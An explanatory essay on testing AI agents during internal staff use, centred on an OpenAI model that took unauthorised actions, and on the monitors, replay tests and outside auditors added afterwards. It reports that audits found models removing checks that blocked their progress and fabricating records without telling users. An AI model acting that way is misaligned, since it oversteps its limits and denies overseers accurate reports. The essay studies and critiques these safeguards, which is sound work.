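Developers often let their own staff use a model before anyone else. The tasks are real, they can last for days, and the agent may act on live systems, so this is online evaluation even though the public has no access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in isolated environments and release to customers.

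In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had given some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During this use, the model took unauthorised actions that existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. Some sequences of actions led to an outcome that nobody would have approved, although each action looked acceptable by itself. A test that scores one action at a time would miss such outcomes, however many actions it covered.

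OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. The team then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

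The pause is good evidence that internal use can reveal problems before the public encounters them, but the evidence that the safeguards solved the problem is weaker. The team tested the safeguards on incidents much like those that had inspired them, and researchers who attacked the Go program KataGo found that a defence against known failures may not work against new ones. The recreated tasks also did not always lead to the same misbehaviour, so some may have tested the safeguards only lightly. OpenAI says that models which improved on tests derived from real incidents also behaved more safely in later use, which is the right thing to check, but it gives no figures.

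Internal use is also much smaller than public use. Suppose 5,000 employees each give an agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and none of these three million tasks ends in a serious failure. The failure rate could still be one in a million, which would mean about 100 serious failures in 100 million public tasks. Employees of an AI company are also unusual users who write a lot of code, know the model's weaknesses and seldom try to misuse it. But their agents may have access to the company's own code and computers, so a failure at this stage can be serious even though few people are involved.

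OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring of internal use and replayed conversations alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. In the audits, other agents use large amounts of computation to search for failures. Infobae reports that the audits found models that removed checks blocking their progress and models that fabricated records without telling the user. Failures found this way show what a model can do, but not how often it does it.

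Until recently, outsiders had to rely on a company's own account of such results. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models in training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they lack the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.
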